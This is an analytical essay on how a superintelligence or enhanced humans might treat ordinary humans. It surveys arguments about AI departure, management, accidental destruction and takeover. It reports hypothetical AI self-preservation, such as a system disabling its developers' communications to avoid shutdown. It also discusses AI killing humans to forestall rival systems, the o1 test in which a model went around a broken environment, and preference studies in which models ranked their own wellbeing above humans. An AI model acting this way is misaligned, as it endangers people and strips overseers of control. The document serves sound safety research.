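# Left Behind, Kept or Fought: How a Superintelligence or Enhanced Humans Might Treat Everyone Else

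## What could more capable successors do with the humans who remain?

Writers on the future of technology have long asked how ordinary people would fare beside much more capable beings. These beings might be machines, or they might be people or their descendants who have used technology to raise their own abilities. Either group might separate from the rest of humanity, keep it under its care or control, fight it, crowd it out without meaning to, or live alongside it.

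A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described something close to it, an "ultraintelligent machine" that can far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected such a machine to build better ones, which would build better ones still. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quotes Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and distinguishes a weakly superhuman mind, which is like a human's but much faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which differs in kind. Vinge suggests, as an illustration, that a thousand years of dog thought might never add up to one human insight, however fast it ran.

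Enhancement is the use of technology, such as genetic changes, drugs or implants, to raise a person's capacities beyond the usual human range. A drug that let someone remember every page they had ever read would count, but reading glasses don't, because they only bring a person's eyesight back into that range. Unenhanced humans are people who lack enhancements, either by choice or because they can't get them.

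Authors disagree over what "posthuman" means. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, use it to mean a new species. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, uses it to mean a being who may have an indefinite health-span, far greater intellectual faculties than any current human and control over its own emotions. The second sense is more useful here because capacities matter more than ancestry. A posthuman is therefore a being, descended from or made out of humans, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human, whether or not it belongs to a separate species. A successor is any agent, whether an AI system or a posthuman, that is much more capable than unenhanced humans, whether or not those humans still exist.

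### The possible outcomes

Successors who choose disengagement pursue their aims elsewhere and neither rule nor help humans. Under management, successors keep humans alive and set the terms of their lives; the zoo is the harshest form. Successors can also destroy humans as a side effect, without hostility, through an industrial expansion in which their energy use, mining and construction grow very fast in places where people live. Either side can start a fight. With AI systems, the usual fear is takeover, in which systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power.

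The table gives an example for each pairing of successor and outcome. The emulated minds in its last column are computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to think and act as those people would.

| | AI systems | Genetically or neurally enhanced people | Emulated minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | A superintelligence sends a small factory to an asteroid, builds what it needs there and stops answering messages from Earth. | Enhanced families found their own settlements off Earth and lose interest in the countries they came from. | Emulations move to computers in orbit around the sun, where power is plentiful. |
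| Manage | An AI system runs the economy, pays every human a pension and decides what humans may build. | An enhanced civil service assigns unenhanced people their schools, jobs and housing. | Administrators who think a thousand times faster than the voters draft each new law before the voters have read the last one. |
| Destroy as a side effect | Machines cover farmland with power stations until harvests fail. | Enhanced investors bid up land and energy until unenhanced people cannot afford food. | Emulations multiply by copying, and their data centres take the electricity that cities need. |
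| Fight | An AI system expects its developers to shut it down and disables their communications first. | Unenhanced militias burn gene clinics, and enhanced officers answer with a coup. | A government orders the servers off, and the emulations on them attack its power grid. |
| Live alongside | AI-run firms and human households own property under one legal code and trade with each other. | An enhanced surgeon and her unenhanced brother vote in the same elections. | A dead man's emulation keeps his job, pays tax and telephones his grandchildren. |

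A war and an industrial expansion could kill the same number of people but call for quite different precautions. Armies and treaties may deter a successor that is considering an attack, but they do much less to stop one that is building power stations and has given humans no thought. One outcome can also follow another, since successors who leave may come back and managers may lose interest in the people they look after.

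### Machines and enhanced people

Enhanced people would start out inside human society. They would be citizens from birth and have human motives, and most would have parents, siblings or friends who are not enhanced. An AI system has no human relatives, may have no legal standing, and has whatever motives its design and training happened to produce, which may not resemble human ones.

Bostrom, a philosopher who defends enhancement, draws a line in much the same place. For enhanced people, he relies on the laws and institutions that already stop some citizens from enslaving or killing others, and he points out that these work even though citizens differ widely in strength and intelligence. He treats separately any single being or small group able to take over the planet, such as superintelligent machines. He argues that the creator of such a machine would have to make a strong case that launching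 it was safer than the alternative. The difference makes sense because a court can restrain one person among many roughly similar people but is not much use against something that could overpower the whole state, so its creator has to build the safeguard into its character from the start.

Successors who began as humans may be no safer than machines, though. One of Vinge's reviewers warned him that raising the intelligence of individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge accepted the point. He wrote that evolution has taught people to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one developed from a human mind. Moravec (1993), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar view in *The Age of Robots*. He argued that enslaving a human takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance, whereas an engineer could build a robot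 to enjoy the role. He therefore expected trouble from people who turned themselves into machines, since no built-in law would bind them.

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, the AI researcher de Garis (1990) raises the opposite worry. He coined "artilect" for an artificial intellect, and imagined one that experiments on its own structure and keeps the changes that work. These changes could alter its "moral circuits", so the sympathy its makers gave it might not last.

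Moravec and de Garis disagree about how firmly anyone can fix the motives of a new mind. If engineers can fix them firmly, a designed mind is safer than an enhanced person with a grudge. If they can't, human motives at least have a long track record, though parts of it are bad. Both men were more confident on this point than their evidence justified, since neither had such a machine to examine.

Implants and emulated minds blur the line between the two cases. Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Two involve computers that "wake up", singly or as large networks. Another is biological improvement of the human intellect, and the last is an interface between person and computer so intimate that the user counts as superhuman. A person might take this last route gradually, with no clear moment at which he became a machine. Moravec imagined replacing every part of the body and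 brain with a superior artificial substitute while preserving the person. Scaling up from the circuitry of the retina, he estimated that emulating a whole brain would take about ten trillion arithmetic operations per second, equivalent to ten thousand supercomputers in 1993.

An emulation would begin with a citizen's memories and affections, much like an enhanced human. But it would also be software, which its owner or the emulation itself could copy, speed up or edit. Moravec suggests that voters might let someone emigrate to space as an emboldened copy while a second copy stayed on Earth, "psychologically modified to prefer staying". If editors can rewrite an emulation's wish to travel, they can presumably rewrite its fondness for unenhanced humans too. The change could also be gradual. Vinge argues that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he wonders what fellow-feeling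 the later mind could have with the person it once was. An emulated or heavily enhanced mind could thus start out close to human and become more like an AI.

### How the question arose

In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article for *AI Magazine*, de Garis (1989) predicted that a dispute over "who or what is to be the dominant species" would come to dominate twenty-first-century politics. He is mostly remembered for expecting a war between supporters and opponents of building artilects, but his 1990 paper also considers what the artilects themselves might do. He thought advanced artilects would likely leave Earth, since they would have so many other stars to choose from. But they might first run short of materials and decide to cut the "ecological load" by removing the hungriest of the inferior species, much as people kill mosquitoes without qualms. Artilects that humans had built on a distant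 planet as a precaution might also return to Earth and defeat its defences. De Garis gives no way to tell which of these outcomes is most likely once the machines exist, and his main argument is that humans could never be sure of the attitudes of minds they could not understand.

Moravec's 1993 essay covers several of the table's outcomes in one timeline. In it, human-level robots arrive between 2030 and 2040. Companies run by machines then do nearly all the work, voters tax them, and the money supports what he calls the "comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Humans keep control because robots can't vote and because engineers have written the law into the corporations' minds. But as these corporations compete for customers, they learn to steer people with small cues and nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers", so humans come to be mildly managed while they are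 still formally in charge.

In Moravec's account, the departure comes later, and humans insist on it. Anyone who wants to grow beyond broad human limits must give up legal standing as a human, including the vote, the subsidised income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they get a severance payment and complete freedom in space. Moravec calls these emigrants "Exes", along with companies whose parent firms have failed. He expects Exes who began as people to stay decent, partly because a long-lived being gains from a good reputation. He also expects them to eat neighbours that fall behind, and warns that humans who wait too long to join them may routinely be eaten too.

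It's hard to see what would keep Earth safe from this. Moravec proposes that law-abiding corporations could defend the planet, but he also describes the space frontier as developing faster than Earth's tame economy, so the defenders would presumably fall further behind each year. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said more bluntly that orphaned research divisions would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and turn all the local materials into machines, though he thought later minds should find humans interesting as their ancestors. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a mailing-list post, compares the two forecasters in a way that seems fair to both. Finney reads Moravec as promising only a temporary calm, with the machines leaving Earth alone while their own skills matured, and de Garis as expecting violence much sooner.

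Vinge gave his paper at a NASA symposium in the same year as Moravec's essay, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He did not think extinction was necessarily the worst prospect. Greater minds might use minds of about human ability as parts of larger systems, and these lesser minds would be so single-minded that a person like them today would be put in a mental hospital. The best he could hope for was that humans would become their own successors and treat the "stay-behinds" well, perhaps even letting them seem to be the masters. He offered one principle for this, which he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would have your superiors treat you. Vinge liked the rule but admitted that its payoff in game theory was hard to state. The most capable agent gains nothing obvious by following it, unless it suspects that a more capable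 one exists.

A separate dispute in bioethics concerned genetically enhanced people. The biologist Lee Silver predicted in 1997 that parents would buy genetic advantages for their children until humanity split into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". Annas and colleagues, who work in health law, used that scenario in 2002 to argue for a treaty against cloning and inheritable genetic changes. They wrote that if attempts to engineer better children succeeded, the posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and ordinary humans might strike first. They give thin support for this prediction: Silver's scenario, a series of novels by Nancy Kress, and a sensible doubt that everyone would get equal access to genetic improvement when fewer than a tenth of the world's people had access to contemporary medical care. Unequal access makes a divide more likely, but much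 more would have to happen for that divide to lead to slavery.

In his 2005 reply, Bostrom disputed the assumption that there would be two camps. He expected a continuum of differently modified people, overlapping with the unmodified, with no clear division into sides that could go to war. His argument is strongest for small, gradual enhancements that spread widely. It applies less to a world in which a few people pull far ahead, which is why he set superintelligent machines aside as a separate case.

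The physicist Max Tegmark set out twelve possible outcomes of AI development in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) sums up each in a sentence for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. In three of them nobody builds a superintelligence. The rest include a benevolent dictator that most people welcome, a zookeeper whose charges lament their fate, and conquerors that get rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. There are also two utopias in which humans, cyborgs and emulated minds live together in peace, one based on property rights and the other on abolishing property. None of the twelve has the AI simply leave, which is a gap in the best-known list because De Garis thought leaving was the most credible course for an advanced artilect.

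Vinge's window closes in 2030, and in late 2026 forecasters are arguing over whether he was roughly right. METR, an organisation that measures AI capability, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was making progress at about twice its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible). It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Previously, the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's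 No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below one half. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts badly overstate what AI can do. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that the tasks AI completes reliably are far shorter than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than they predicted. The two sides are partly looking at different companies, since Naam has little data from Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model, and the debate has moved on to what people would do with a superintelligence that shared their aims. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that many who oppose handing the future to AI also concede that, once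 a superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks worse.

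## Would an indifferent superintelligence leave Earth alone?

Suppose a superintelligence neither likes nor dislikes humans and pursues some aim, such as proving theorems or building telescopes, without placing any value on human survival. De Garis, like many people, thought advanced machines would probably leave Earth. In a question session for the *Bankless* podcast, one of the hosts asked the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky why an AI couldn't just blast off and leave people alone.

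### The case for leaving

Almost everything an AI could use is somewhere other than Earth. The Sun alone holds more than 99.8% of the solar system's mass, about 330,000 times as much as Earth. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber expects AIs to expand into space for this reason. He said in a keynote speech, which TelecomTV covered in *Moonshot*, that most resources lie outside our "thin film of biosphere" and that Earth gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

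The move would also be much easier for machines than for people. Tipler (2015) notes in *AI's Will Save Us All* that no animal is adapted to living off Earth, while AIs are. Moravec (1995) writes in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* that a sunlit vacuum kills organic life but is benign for electronics and optics. A small "seed" colony could land on an asteroid and use the local ore and sunlight to build a facility of almost any size. Platt adds in *Superhumanism*, the 1995 *Wired* interview with Moravec, that nobody regulates pollution, noise or safety in the asteroid belt.

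Leaving would also let an AI avoid conflict with humans. Earth is the only place in the solar system where it would have to deal with eight billion people who already own everything there, and even a fight it was sure to win would use up resources. Moravec told Platt that robots would rarely go to war with each other because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Much the same reasoning applies to fighting humans over a planet that holds so little of the available matter.

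An indifferent AI would surely choose the rest of the solar system over Earth if it could have only one, but it may be able to take both.

### Why Moravec expected the calm to end

In Moravec's scenario, robot companies first leave Earth for commercial reasons. Competition for choosy customers forces them into research that needs enormous energies, but voters put high taxes on large, dangerous facilities. The companies therefore move the research to space, send product designs home and receive market feedback in return. When a parent company fails, its space division loses this tie to Earth and starts to redesign itself. The division rarely meets a situation to which its built-in laws apply, and those laws fade as it changes.

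The calm ends when machine organisations run short of undeveloped territory. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) argues that this happens as they grow, and that their success then depends on making better use of matter that somebody already occupies. He estimates that if every hundred atoms in the solar system stored one bit, they could hold 10<sup>30</sup> cities, each with a million human-scale minds. Competitors that had learned to use matter this way and had run out of empty asteroids would see Earth as a large amount of wasted material.

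By 1995 Moravec thought the story would end with a region of converted matter spreading outward, eventually at close to the speed of light. Earth, at its centre, "can hardly escape the transformation". The robots guarding the planet would be helpless because the spreading region would take over the matter they were made of. Moravec thought they might carry on as simulations, defending a simulated Earth full of simulated people, and he told Platt that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

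He is much less clear about how long people would have. In the essay, he says superintelligence could grow for a very long time before noticeably affecting the galaxy. In the interview, he expects machines to use up all the local materials and sunlight quickly. Both could be true, since the galaxy is far bigger than the solar system, but people on Earth would mostly care about the second. His mechanism also depends on competition. An AI with no rivals would be under no pressure to use every planet, though it might still want to.

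### Taking the Sun and the biosphere

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thinks an indifferent AI would take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he concedes that the Sun holds far more energy, but says the relevant comparison is between the energy in the biosphere and the energy needed to extract it. If the biosphere holds more than extraction takes, an AI gains by harvesting it, whatever else it is harvesting. The extra energy might let the AI launch its probes sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise have carried out of range.

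Soares also argues that the AI could kill everyone without touching Earth. It could take the Sun apart or surround it with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's light. He expects the biosphere to freeze in either case.

By his own numbers, the biosphere would be a poor source of energy. He recalls, while admitting that he hasn't checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight on a square metre for a day. All life on Earth would then hold roughly as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet in ten days. The Sun's total output matches that in about 0.4 milliseconds, so an AI with a Dyson sphere would hardly notice the extra energy. An AI still confined to Earth might, but it could get that energy only once.

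The threat to sunlight is more serious, although Earth might not freeze. Energy that a machine uses turns into heat, which the collectors would have to radiate away as infrared. If enough of it reached Earth, the planet could stay fairly warm but go dark. Plants would die, followed by everything that eats them.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

Yudkowsky worked out what it would cost to leave a gap in the sphere for Earth. He was answering enthusiasts for rapid AI development who claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *r*, about 6.4 million metres. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

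$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{r}{d}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{6.4\times 10^{6}}{1.5\times 10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

To spare Earth, the AI would therefore have to give up about one part in two billion of its resources. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send someone $77 just because he is rich.

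Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky start from the same fraction and draw nearly opposite conclusions. I think Yudkowsky's is sounder, because even if the AI would give up little by leaving Earth alone, it would still need some reason to do so.

 Yudkowsky himself says the analogy is meant to support only this narrow point.

The Arnault comparison leaves open whether the AI would care about Earth in particular. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that Arnault would go broke if he gave everyone $77, whereas there is only one Earth to spare. Yudkowsky answered that if Arnault spent $77 on things at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, a tiny fraction of the possible things. That holds for someone who gives at random, but an AI that humans built might not treat their planet as a random item. Even a faint preference for human survival could justify giving up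 so little sunlight, and humans might offer to pay for it. Neither possibility depends much on the size of the solar system. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone. That is roughly one part in 150,000 of the sunlight Earth absorbs, so an AI that wanted people alive could feed them even in a much smaller solar system.

### How industry could overheat the planet

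Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the Dyson sphere is a distraction. He finds it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would ruin Earth's climate. This could happen well before anyone built much around the Sun, and waste heat alone would be enough.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, and humans use about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, or one part in 6,000. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, but at this scale it barely affects the planet's temperature. If an industrial expansion started at present human energy use and doubled every year, using power from a source such as nuclear fusion, it would grow 600-fold in a little over nine years and release heat equal to a tenth of the absorbed sunlight.

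The warming follows from the way hot objects lose heat. A planet radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to shed 10% more heat it has to become about 2.4% hotter. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin, and 2.4% of that is about 6 degrees. The same arithmetic gives these figures for other years:

| Years of doubling | Energy use (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
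|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 5 | 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.5% | 0.3°C |
| 8 | 5.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4% | 2.7°C |
| 9 | 1.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 9% | 5.3°C |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 17% | 10°C |
| 12 | 8.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 68% | 35°C |

Feedbacks would probably add to the warming, since warmer air holds more water vapour and melting ice exposes darker ground. The table also shows that the warning would come late. After five years, waste heat has still caused less warming than humans already have with greenhouse gases, but five years later farming has collapsed across much of the world.

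Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they use sunlight that Earth mostly absorbs anyway, but they would take up land. Vinding's *The future of growth* cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would require panels over all of Earth's land in less than 350 years, and over the oceans too in 400. If energy use doubled every year, panels would have to cover the land in less than 12 years and the whole planet in about 13.

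Yearly doubling is a strong assumption. At 2.3% a year, energy use would take about 280 years to grow 600-fold. Growth could be faster because robots could build more robots without waiting for a workforce to grow up and train, but mines, power stations and factories might still take years to build. Slower growth would postpone the problem and give people more time to respond.

An AI could avoid the damage by moving its industry off Earth in time, or by shading the planet with mirrors. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, or by only hours or days if progress is as fast as MIRI expects. That delay is almost nothing for an AI planning over billions of years, but a completely indifferent AI has no reason to accept even an hour's delay.

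If AIs were racing each other, each would lose more from the delay. Christiano points out that going a few days faster gains little for a whole society of AIs, but may win one of them a much larger share of everything. He thinks this sort of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he expects a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, that AI would lose little by waiting, and human survival would depend almost entirely on whether it cared about humans at all.

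### Would it want that much?

All of this assumes that the AI wants a great deal of energy, and some AIs might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that developers wouldn't settle for such an AI. If OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Developers want systems that solve hard problems, and he argues that training an AI to solve them also trains it to be persistent.

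His example is a hacking test that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

This is good evidence that an AI can be persistent, but weak evidence about how much it would want. The model had a limited goal, and printing the text achieved it. Yudkowsky needs a further argument to show that an AI would want all of the Sun's energy. He thinks training will probably leave an AI with many uncontrolled goals, at least one of which it can always advance a little by spending more energy. He adds that a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work. His argument seems plausible for an AI with many disordered goals, but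 less so for one whose goals have clear limits in space and time. We don't yet know which kind training would produce.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require every AI to be greedy. As he puts it, some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but that doesn't prevent Elon Musk from existing. With many developers building many systems, one greedy AI could be enough to endanger Earth unless the others restrained it. An AI with modest aims might not be safe either. Christiano notes that an AI might discount the future steeply and so do damage by refusing to delay its expansion.

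Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, that even an AI interested only in software would need physical resources, because software runs on machines that need metal and power. They point out that humans evolved on the surface with no particular interest in what lies a hundred meters down, but still dug enormous mines because they wanted things made of metal.

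### Does it have to start on Earth?

The first superintelligence will almost certainly begin on Earth, because the chips, power stations and factories are here. Its effect on Earth depends on how much it builds here before it leaves.

Moravec's seed colony suggests that a superintelligence might not need to build much, but a seed would start far behind Earth's existing industry. If it began with one megawatt of power, it would need about 24 doublings to match what humans already use, which is 20 million times as much. If industry on Earth doubled its power use every year, it would be close to overheating the planet after nine years. A seed growing at the same rate would by then produce about 500 megawatts, half the output of a large nuclear reactor. An AI in a hurry would therefore have good reason to use Earth's factories first.

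The comparison changes if industry can grow faster in space, as Moravec expected. A seed that doubled every month would match present human energy use in two years. Nobody knows whether that is possible, since nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from asteroid ore. A patient AI could also accept the slower start, but that wouldn't protect Earth from a less patient rival.

An AI could also go to space without leaving Earth, because a program can copy itself to an asteroid and keep running in its old data centre. De Garis and Moravec both describe departure as though the machines would be either on Earth or in space. An AI that can be in both places would need a reason to give up Earth.

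### Would it worry about rivals?

Soares argues that an AI with no use for Earth might still refuse to leave humans alone, because people who had just built one superintelligence could build another. The second AI could threaten the first even if humans themselves were no match for it. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than securing all of the AI's infrastructure against whatever humans built next, or than running a surveillance system that clever people were constantly trying to defeat.

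This worry is more pressing if the AI leaves Earth. If Yudkowsky is right that a company would replace an AI that ran off into the woods, it would presumably also replace one that ran off to the asteroids. The AI would leave behind people with the skill, equipment and commercial motive to create a competitor. They might also object to what it was building in space. In Finney's summary of de Garis, the people who want to build artilects flee to space to do it, and their opponents pursue them.

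Christiano thinks Soares exaggerates the resources needed to guard against humans. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to cut the chance of serious trouble from humanity to below one in a billion. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same discussion, suggests that several superintelligent police officers for every human would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. Neither backs these figures with a detailed model, but the difference in resources would eventually be enormous. An AI that captured 1% of the Sun's output would have more than 20 million times as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth, which is the most solar power a rival confined to Earth could collect.

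The danger to humans is greatest before that point, while the AI's lead is small and a second superintelligence could still catch up. Christiano accepts that a weak AI might find it hard to make sure humans were no threat without killing them. Once the AI is far ahead, it has the resources to guard them instead, but the guards would have to stay on Earth and decide which computers people could build. That would be a form of management, even if the rest of the AI had gone to the asteroids.

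## Would it spare humans if that cost almost nothing?

Christiano mainly criticizes Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* for hardly considering AIs that aren't completely indifferent to humans. He guesses that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone than by working around them. With so little to gain, he argues, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI killed everyone.

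Sparing humans would mostly mean a delay for the AI. Suppose an AI expects to use the stars for ten billion years and waits a month to avoid wrecking Earth. A month is about one part in 120 billion of that time, which falls inside Christiano's range. People spend larger shares of their resources on things they barely care about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, help aliens or respect gods they don't believe in. An AI has what this literature might call a small motive if human survival is a tiny but nonzero share of its aims.

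An AI with only a small motive to spare humans might save their lives and little else. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ranks the options by the resources they would take. Preserving Earth would take the most, though he thinks it would still probably be less than a billionth of what the AI has. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boil would take less, and scanning their brains and keeping them only as emulations might take a trillionth. In the comments, he suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build the shelters, then pause, probably for less than a month, while it moved everyone in. It would have to move over 250 million people a day, roughly twenty times as many as airlines carry, although it would also have far more industry than humans do now.

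### Would it care in the right way?

Soares accepts that an AI may well care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He doubts that it would care about humans themselves, and says that getting it to do so even a little is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of giving an AI the aims its makers intend. He cites two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so a superintelligence won't become kind just by being clever. The fragility of value is the idea that a goal which leaves out one part of what people care about can lead to a future they would find worthless. If both are right, most of the difficulty is in making the AI care about the right thing, and this is no easier if it only needs to care a little.

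Soares illustrates this with people who want to preserve nature. They might also abolish the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to their own taste, and end up with something quite unlike the original. An AI that was fond of humans might likewise replace them with an improved imitation, which Soares counts as killing everyone. One of Greenblatt's commenters compares this to satisfying a wish for a pet with a plush toy.

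*Niceness is unnatural*, an essay by Soares, gives a reason to expect this sort of mismatch. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and kindness was a by-product, so the human version depends on many details of how people lived. A very different mind would not share those details, and people might not recognise its version as kindness.

Christiano thinks this long list of details helps his side. If many separate things each made humans a little kinder, other minds probably have their own sources of kindness, and it would be strange if none of them had any effect. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for treating people well. As for the facsimile, he says someone trying to help a weaker creature would normally ask what it wanted, find out that it didn't want to be replaced, and try something else. Soares changed his view slightly during this exchange,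 coming to think that an AI might keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, though he would only commit to a chance of at least one in a thousand.

The answer depends largely on whether the AI cares about humans in general or about particular people. If it only wants the universe to contain humans, facsimiles would satisfy that wish, probably better than the originals. They wouldn't satisfy a wish not to harm the eight billion people already alive. Christiano's argument is persuasive for an AI that cares about those people, but nobody has shown that training would produce one.

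An AI with a slight preference for keeping humans alive also may not devote even a small share of its resources to them. Another of Greenblatt's commenters imagines a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper spends the whole budget on peaches rather than putting 1% of it toward apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans in it, other things being equal, and still let them die because a billionth of everything it could reach is an entire galaxy, which it would rather use for something else.

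Some figures from a reader of Redwood Research show how this could happen. If an AI loses one point for each human it kills and gains a thousand points for each star it uses, it values eight billion lives as much as eight million stars. It would kill everyone if slowing its expansion to save them made it lose even one galaxy like ours, which has more than a hundred billion stars. The reader, however, expected such an AI to slow down and save people.

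Greenblatt replies that he means a different sort of caring, in which an agent sets aside a share of its resources, however large they turn out to be. Humans often behave like this. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answer that this is a quirk of human minds and that a superintelligence would compare the options and take the better one. He is surely right that this sort of caring is possible, since humans have it, but it is much harder to say how often training would produce it.

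### Evidence from today's language models

Developers may well build the first superintelligence out of something like present language models, so several groups have tested how these models weigh human lives against other things. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers then used each model's choices to give every outcome a score, or utility. A larger gap between two scores meant that the model chose the higher-scoring outcome more reliably. These scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

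To compare lives, they varied the number at stake and fitted a curve for each group *X*:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

*U* is the utility of saving *N* lives in the group, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the model's choices. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of lives saved at which their utilities are equal. By this measure, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

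The logarithm makes these ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them, because a fairly modest preference for one country can turn into a tenfold exchange rate. If two groups have the same *a*, a ratio of ten to one means that their scores differ by about 2.3 times *a*, which is also the difference between ten lives and one life in either group.

Even at face value, the results are less bleak for human survival than they sound. Valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one is unfair, but a tenth is a hundred million times larger than a billionth. A superintelligence with preferences like these would probably have more than enough reason to keep Americans alive. The comparison is rough because the models were weighing lives against other lives, not against galaxies.

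These exchange rates also change with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the test on five models with 50 outcomes. They asked each question on its own and then as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices. The order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to one human life varied by a factor of 1.89. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

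A model's choices may also be weak evidence of what it will work for. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes contests in which models produced work for outcomes they had rated high or low. They didn't reliably do better work for the high-rated outcomes, and a wider gap between the two ratings made no detectable difference. Models did no better with 1,000 human lives at stake than with nothing at stake. The preferences may be shallow, or the models may already have been writing as well as they could.

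Some experiments directly compare how models treat humans and AIs. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked the values of ten models twice, once for situations in which their actions affected humans and once for situations in which they affected other AIs. The more capable the model, the more closely its two rankings agreed (a correlation of 0.85). This could be a good sign of consistency, but it is no evidence that capable models have special concern for humans. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) studied choices between self-preservation and harm to humans in 570 simulations with 11 models, each lasting 13 rounds. The default prompt told every agent that its "primary goal is to survive", so the results can't separate a model's own motives from its willingness to follow that instruction.

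None of these models had any power over the outcomes they were ranking. A superintelligence would have been through much more training, and it might think about its aims and revise them. Christiano and Soares disagree about which preferences would survive that training and revision, and no questionnaire for present models can settle the question. A test of the small motive would need to ask a model whether it would give up a billionth of everything else it wanted so that humans survived, and then somehow check that its answer reflected its actual preferences.

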